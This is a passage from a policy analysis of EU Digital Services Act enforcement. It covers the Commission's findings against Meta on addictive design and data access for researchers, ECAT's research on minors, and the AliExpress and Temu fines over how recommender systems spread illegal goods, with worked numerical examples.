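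The proposed remedies differ more. The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll "by default", whereas it suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll "over time". A default is clearer, but users can normally change it. If a 14-year-old could switch infinite scroll back on with one tap, the new setting might be as easy to get around as the time limits the Commission already rejects. The Commission also wants effective screen-time breaks and a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system, but it doesn't say how much less.

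The law firm Slaughter and May questions whether the Commission may force a platform to change its design when the DSA neither bans nor defines addictive design. It adds that recommender systems are meant to engage users, that advertisers fund the platforms for this reason, and that small businesses use Instagram and Facebook to find customers. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) also calls the legal basis for the findings contestable, and argues that the findings are better understood as strategic and symbolic.

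The DSA's duties to assess and reduce risks explicitly extend to recommender systems and interfaces, so this criticism is wrong if it means that the Act doesn't cover design. The critics have a stronger case about the particular remedies. No provision specifically requires infinite scroll to be off by default, and Meta could argue that it may choose another effective measure.

Slaughter and May also thinks the Commission is acting too early, because the Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act covering addictive design at the end of 2026. Meta's lawyers can ask why the EU needs a new law if the existing one already covers addictive design. But legislators may want a clear rule for everyone even where a regulator could get the same result case by case, and slow cases like this one are a good reason to want one.

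### Rabbit holes and researchers' access to data

In July the Commission said it was still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. Its findings of 6 November on that subject concerned only TikTok. Its later announcements about Meta dealt with reporting tools and scam advertisements. The advertisements had produced billions of impressions in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* of 3 December. So there is still no official finding on whether Instagram narrows a teenager's feed in the way the Commission says TikTok does. The TikTok test results can't be applied to Instagram, because Meta's recommender systems are different software trained on different users.

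Outside researchers could help to fill the gap. The DSA requires very large platforms to give certain researchers adequate access to public data, such as the number of likes, comments and reposts on a post, so that they can study systemic risks. But on 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's procedures and tools made it difficult to get this data and left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to Slaughter and May.

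Poor data of this kind can ruin a study of recommendations even when the researchers' test accounts work perfectly. The accounts record what the feed shows, but researchers also need to know how common a topic is on the platform to tell whether the feed favours it.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 public videos are about dieting, and that dieting makes up 20% of what a test account receives. The feed shows dieting four times as often as it occurs among public videos. If the company's data tool leaves out half of the dieting videos, dieting seems to make up only 25 of 975 videos, or 2.6%, and the feed appears to amplify it nearly eight times. If the tool leaves out half of all the other videos instead, the feed appears to amplify dieting only about twice. Researchers who do not know what is missing cannot correct for it, and the company can dismiss their results as based on incomplete data.

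Meta replied that it was not in breach and that it had changed its data access tools since the DSA came into force. TikTok said it was reviewing the findings, but argued that looser safeguards could put the DSA in conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and asked regulators to explain how to reconcile the two. The question is reasonable, since public posts contain personal data, and it might justify giving researchers less data, but hardly unreliable data. The commitments Meta gave in November 2026 closed only the parts of the case on reporting and appeals, so the charge about data access appears to remain open.

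Researchers need the platforms' internal data to find out which users saw a video or how long they watched, since even full access to public data would not reveal this. Vetted researchers can request some internal data under an EU framework that took effect on 29 October 2025, five days after the findings.

### ECAT's research on minors

ECAT's 2025 research workshop was about the risks that online platforms pose to the mental and physical health of children and young people. About 100 researchers came to Seville, according to ECAT's *Major platforms, minor users* (2026), which announces the book of abstracts. ECAT received 52 submissions from fields including law, computer science, psychology and sociology, and its researchers chose 14. The topics included the effect of social media on sleep, ways to follow young people over long periods, and how to categorise harms. Experts at the event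 called for stronger age verification and more openness about design, and many wanted better access to data.

ECAT published the book on 18 May 2026, between the two sets of findings about minors on Meta's services. The book and the findings overlap in subject, but the book came from an open academic workshop, and its abstract about sleep is not evidence about Instagram.

On its news page, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) also describes recent publications meant to help platforms identify risks and countermeasures, and to show what young people gain from social media. These could matter in later cases, because a company will find it hard to call a risk unforeseeable once the Commission's own scientists have described it publicly. ECAT also reports a November meeting where European experts discussed their projects on systemic risks with ECAT and DG CONNECT, the department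 that runs the cases. The research therefore reaches that department, at least in general terms.

ECAT does not mention Meta in its account of the workshop, and the Commission does not name ECAT in its announcements of the April and July findings. Neither credits ECAT, in these documents, with a part in the 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. The Commission does thank civil society organisations and child protection experts for supporting its work on under-13s. It also credits Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which investigated Meta's reporting tools with it and passed on dozens of user complaints. The Commission may leave ECAT out because it regards the centre's scientists as its own staff. If so, the omission is not evidence that they stayed out of the Meta case.

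## How did recommendations figure in the AliExpress and Temu cases?

The Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million two months later, both over illegal goods. In each decision it found, among other faults, that the company had not properly assessed how its recommendations could spread those goods. The Temu decision was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA to deal with a recommender system, since the earlier decision against X did not cover X's feed.

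### Why recommendations matter to illegal goods

A count of illegal listings shows how much of a marketplace's catalogue is illegal, but not how often shoppers see those products. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 listings, of which 100, or 1%, are illegal. Its recommender system shows each legal product 10 times a day and each illegal one 30 times, perhaps because counterfeits are cheap and attract clicks. Shoppers then see legal products 99,000 times a day and illegal ones 3,000 times, so 2.9% of the products they see are illegal.

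If each recommendation is an independent draw, a shopper who scrolls past 50 of them has about a 78% chance of seeing at least one illegal product. The chance would be about 40% if the system treated all listings alike.

Deleting half of the illegal listings at random would cut their share of the listings shoppers see to about 1.5%. Making the recommendation system treat all listings alike would cut it to 1% without deleting anything. A company that counts only the listings it removes will miss the effect of its recommendations. The Commission's announcements do not include a comparable ratio for AliExpress or Temu, so the real effect could be larger or smaller than in the example.

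### AliExpress's commitments

The Commission opened proceedings against AliExpress, part of the Chinese group Alibaba, on 14 March 2024. It suspected breaches of ten articles of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* (2024). Among other things, it questioned whether AliExpress explained the main criteria behind its recommendations and offered a version without profiling.

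Two of the Commission's suspicions concerned ways of selling illegal goods that don't depend on the recommender system. One was that sellers used "hidden links", which lead to fake listings for something illegal, usually a counterfeit. For example, a seller might list a plain phone case and tell buyers elsewhere online that the link will get them a fake designer bag. Software that scans the listing's photos and description will find only a phone case. The Commission also suspected that some influencers in AliExpress's affiliate programme were promoting illegal or harmful products.

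On 18 June 2025 the Commission made a set of commitments from AliExpress binding for five years. AliExpress was the second platform to settle in this way, after TikTok over TikTok Lite. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) sets out what the company promised:

- A specialised outside firm will look for hidden links, in addition to AliExpress's own monitoring, and AliExpress will strengthen its penalties for sellers and affiliates who use them.
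- AliExpress will screen affiliates before they join the programme.
- Shoppers, with or without an account, will get a "user-friendly option" to control personalisation in each recommender system, and a plain-language explanation of how AliExpress recommends products.
- Eligible researchers may collect public data automatically, download it through a dedicated interface or request customised datasets.

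AliExpress must also report to an independent "Monitoring Trustee", who tells the Commission whether the company is keeping its promises. The trustee's first report was due in November 2025.

Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thinks AliExpress's recommender commitments lack detail. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that a "user-friendly option" is not a measurable goal. He wants AliExpress to disclose which data its recommender systems use and how much weight they give each kind. He acknowledges that AliExpress may have given the Commission more detailed commitments in confidence.

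He is right about the option, because AliExpress could put a switch three menus deep and still call it user-friendly. Publishing the weights is more debatable, since dishonest sellers could use them to push their listings up the ranking. The weights also would not show how often the system recommends illegal goods, and researchers need a record of what shoppers saw to measure that. The data-access commitments might help them get one. But Chapman notes that the published text does not define "systemic risk" or "publicly available data", so AliExpress could interpret both narrowly.

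These commitments give shoppers more information and choice, but even if they were precise, someone who switched off personalisation might still get a recommendation for an unsafe toy.

### The AliExpress fine

The Commission pursued the rest of the case separately. On the day it accepted the commitments, it issued preliminary findings on how AliExpress assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission said AliExpress had overlooked its limited moderation resources, failed to enforce penalties against repeat offenders and left its moderation systems open to manipulation by traders.

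That public summary did not mention recommendations, though the final decision did. The Commission presumably raised the point in the full findings or later in the case, since AliExpress had a right to answer it.

On 20 July 2026 the Commission imposed the fine, as it announced in the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). It was the largest under the Act up to then. The Commission found three faults in how AliExpress had assessed its risks:

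- AliExpress did not properly assess whether it had enough staff to review suspect products. It overestimated how well it detected and removed them, and it did not take realistic account of its moderators' workload.
- It did not properly assess how its recommendation and advertising systems worsened the spread of illegal products. In the Commission's tests, AliExpress recommended or advertised many such products before effectively removing them.
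- It relied on a single numerical indicator, which did not adequately measure whether moderation kept illegal products from appearing or from coming back in a similar form.

The Commission also found that AliExpress had done too little to reduce the risk. Many illegal products stayed online for several weeks after AliExpress had detected them, and shops stayed active after AliExpress had sanctioned them. Sellers avoided compliance checks by putting products in the wrong category, and AliExpress had too few staff to catch them. Sellers also got around a "brand authorisation" system intended to keep out counterfeits.

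Slow removal makes the fault with recommendations more serious. If an unsafe toy stays listed for three weeks, the system can keep recommending it and people can keep buying it the whole time. Few people will see a listing that is removed within an hour, however highly the system ranks it.

The Commission has not said how many products it tested or how it ran the tests. One possible method is to record what AliExpress recommends and then check which of those listings the company later removes as illegal. AliExpress could hardly deny that those products were illegal, but the method would miss every illegal product the company did not remove.

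The published result shows that AliExpress showed illegal products to shoppers. It does not establish that AliExpress recommended them more often than legal ones, as it did in the invented example. The Commission probably did not need to prove that, because this charge was about what AliExpress had failed to assess.

AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it ignored its "sound risk management framework" and "significant, proactive enhancements" (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). Recent improvements may not help the company much, because the Commission based the fine on a breach that lasted at least until June 2025. The Commission says it counted the newness of the Act in AliExpress's favour.

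### Temu and the mystery shopping

In 2024 the consumer organisation BEUC complained to the Commission that Temu, another Chinese-owned marketplace, did not check its traders well enough, manipulated shoppers and failed to explain how it recommends products, according to BEUC's *Commission’s findings on Temu is a first step*. The Commission opened proceedings on 31 October 2024, issued preliminary findings on 28 July 2025 and fined Temu on 28 May 2026.

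The European Commission fined Temu €200 million over its 2024 risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu relied on general information about online retail when it should have used evidence about its own service, and it seriously underestimated how often shoppers come across illegal products. It also did not properly assess how its recommender systems and promotion by affiliated influencers could spread those products further.

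The Commission used mystery shopping to show that Temu had underestimated the problem. Testers bought products as ordinary customers would and then examined them. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A "high percentage" of the baby toys posed medium to high risks, because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. The announcement does not give the percentages or the number of products.

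Consumer groups have published figures from their own tests. Euroconsumers' *Systemic failures in product compliance on Temu and Shein* reports that only one of 27 chargers from Temu fully complied with the rules. A charger can pass basic safety tests and still not fully comply, so the 26 out of 27 figure can't replace the percentage the Commission did not give.

The Commission's result also depends on how the testers chose the products. If they picked the most suspicious chargers, the failure rate for all chargers on Temu would be lower than in the test. The Commission also had evidence of high non-compliance from EU customs and market surveillance authorities, but their inspectors may have picked out suspicious goods too.

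Mystery shopping does not test recommendations. If nine in ten chargers on a platform were unsafe, a recommender system that showed nothing but unsafe ones would raise the share that shoppers see by only ten percentage points, to 100%. The system could do more harm by showing chargers to people who had come to buy something else. The Commission's announcement mentions no test of whether Temu's system did this. The finding about recommendations may still be sound, because the Commission could establish from Temu's report that the company had not examined the question properly.

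Slaughter and May (2026) objects that the Act defines the duty to assess risk too vaguely, so platforms must explain why their service is dangerous and then wait to hear whether they have done enough. The objection has some force for recommender systems, because the Act sets no method for measuring how much they amplify illegal goods. It is much weaker for the complaint about general industry information, because Temu did not need detailed guidance to know that an assessment of its own service should use evidence about that service.

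When the Commission issued its preliminary findings in July 2025, Temu said it would "continue to cooperate fully", according to Customer Experience Dive. That October, it responded to a Danish consumer group's concerns about unsafe products. In its *Statement to Danish Consumer Council* (2025), Temu says it had removed listings identical to the items it did not dispute. It asks the group to send links to any similar products and promises to review its "algorithmic and manual detection processes" in response. The offer is useful, but it leaves consumer groups to do some of the searching that Temu is expected to do under the Act.

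### Action plans and appeals

Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit an action plan, and the Commission accepted it on 26 October. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu will carry out a risk analysis specific to its platform, use reliable metrics, assess the limits of its moderation and examine whether its recommender systems increase the spread of illegal goods. It will also look at how sellers use Temu's features to promote illegal listings. Temu has four months, until late February 2027, to produce an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026.

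The plan requires Temu to study its recommendations, but none of the publicly described measures requires it to change them. On 17 November, three weeks after accepting the plan, the European Commission issued new preliminary findings on Temu's separate duty to reduce risks under Article 35. The Commission objects to Temu's product checks, moderation and sanctions, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

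*Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Commission's findings. Temu asks sellers for safety test reports on only a very small share of products, and often does not check the reports it gets. It classes toys, electronics and cosmetics as high risk but does not prioritise them in physical checks. When it closes a store, the trader can keep selling through others. The Commission published no figures for these findings. Their three headings do not include recommendations. Temu can still reply, and it faces a second fine if the Commission confirms the findings.

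AliExpress's action plan was due on 20 October 2026. The Board then has a month, followed by a month for the Commission, so if AliExpress submitted the plan on the deadline, the Commission's decision would be due around 20 December.

*AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026) reports that AliExpress said it would appeal the fine, although the company told Jahangir only that it was reviewing its options. Slaughter and May noted in June that Temu could appeal to the EU's General Court. Temu's action plan does not mean it accepts the decision, since X also submitted a plan while challenging its fine.

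### What remains open against Temu

The fine did not settle the parts of the case about addictive design and the transparency of Temu's recommender system. Customer Experience Dive reported in 2025 that the Commission was still investigating both. In November 2026, BEUC was still urging the Commission to finish its investigations into Temu.

Temu has changed some of its game-like features under a different law. On 26 November 2026, national consumer authorities accepted its promise to end "forced gamification", such as a "spin the wheel" game that shoppers had to play before entering the marketplace. Temu will also stop using pressure-selling messages such as "almost sold out", according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026).

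These commitments remove some of the features the Commission might call addictive, but they do not close the DSA case. They cover games that shoppers are forced to play, so Temu may be able to keep optional ones. None of the main commitments the Commission lists requires Temu to explain how it recommends products.

### Who gathered the evidence?

The Commission does not name ECAT in its announcement of either fine. For Temu, the evidence it lists includes the company's risk reports and answers, information from third parties, data from customs and market surveillance authorities, and the mystery shopping, which an independent testing organisation carried out for the Commission. It would be unsurprising if ECAT took no part in the mystery shopping, because its researchers study algorithms and the work required a laboratory that can test chargers and toys.

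A year earlier, the European Commission had described the same exercise differently, saying in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2025) that it had conducted the mystery shopping itself.

In 2024, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency advertised for outside help with evidence gathering. The call closed on 23 September, just over five weeks before the Commission opened the Temu case. The Commission may have found the testing organisation through this call, but its announcement of the fine does not name the organisation or explain how it was hired.

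The AliExpress tests are closer to ECAT's expertise, because they examined what the platform recommended and advertised. The Commission attributes them to its "services", a general term for its departments that would cover ECAT. This is the best hint of ECAT's involvement in either case, but DG CONNECT or a contractor could have run the tests instead.
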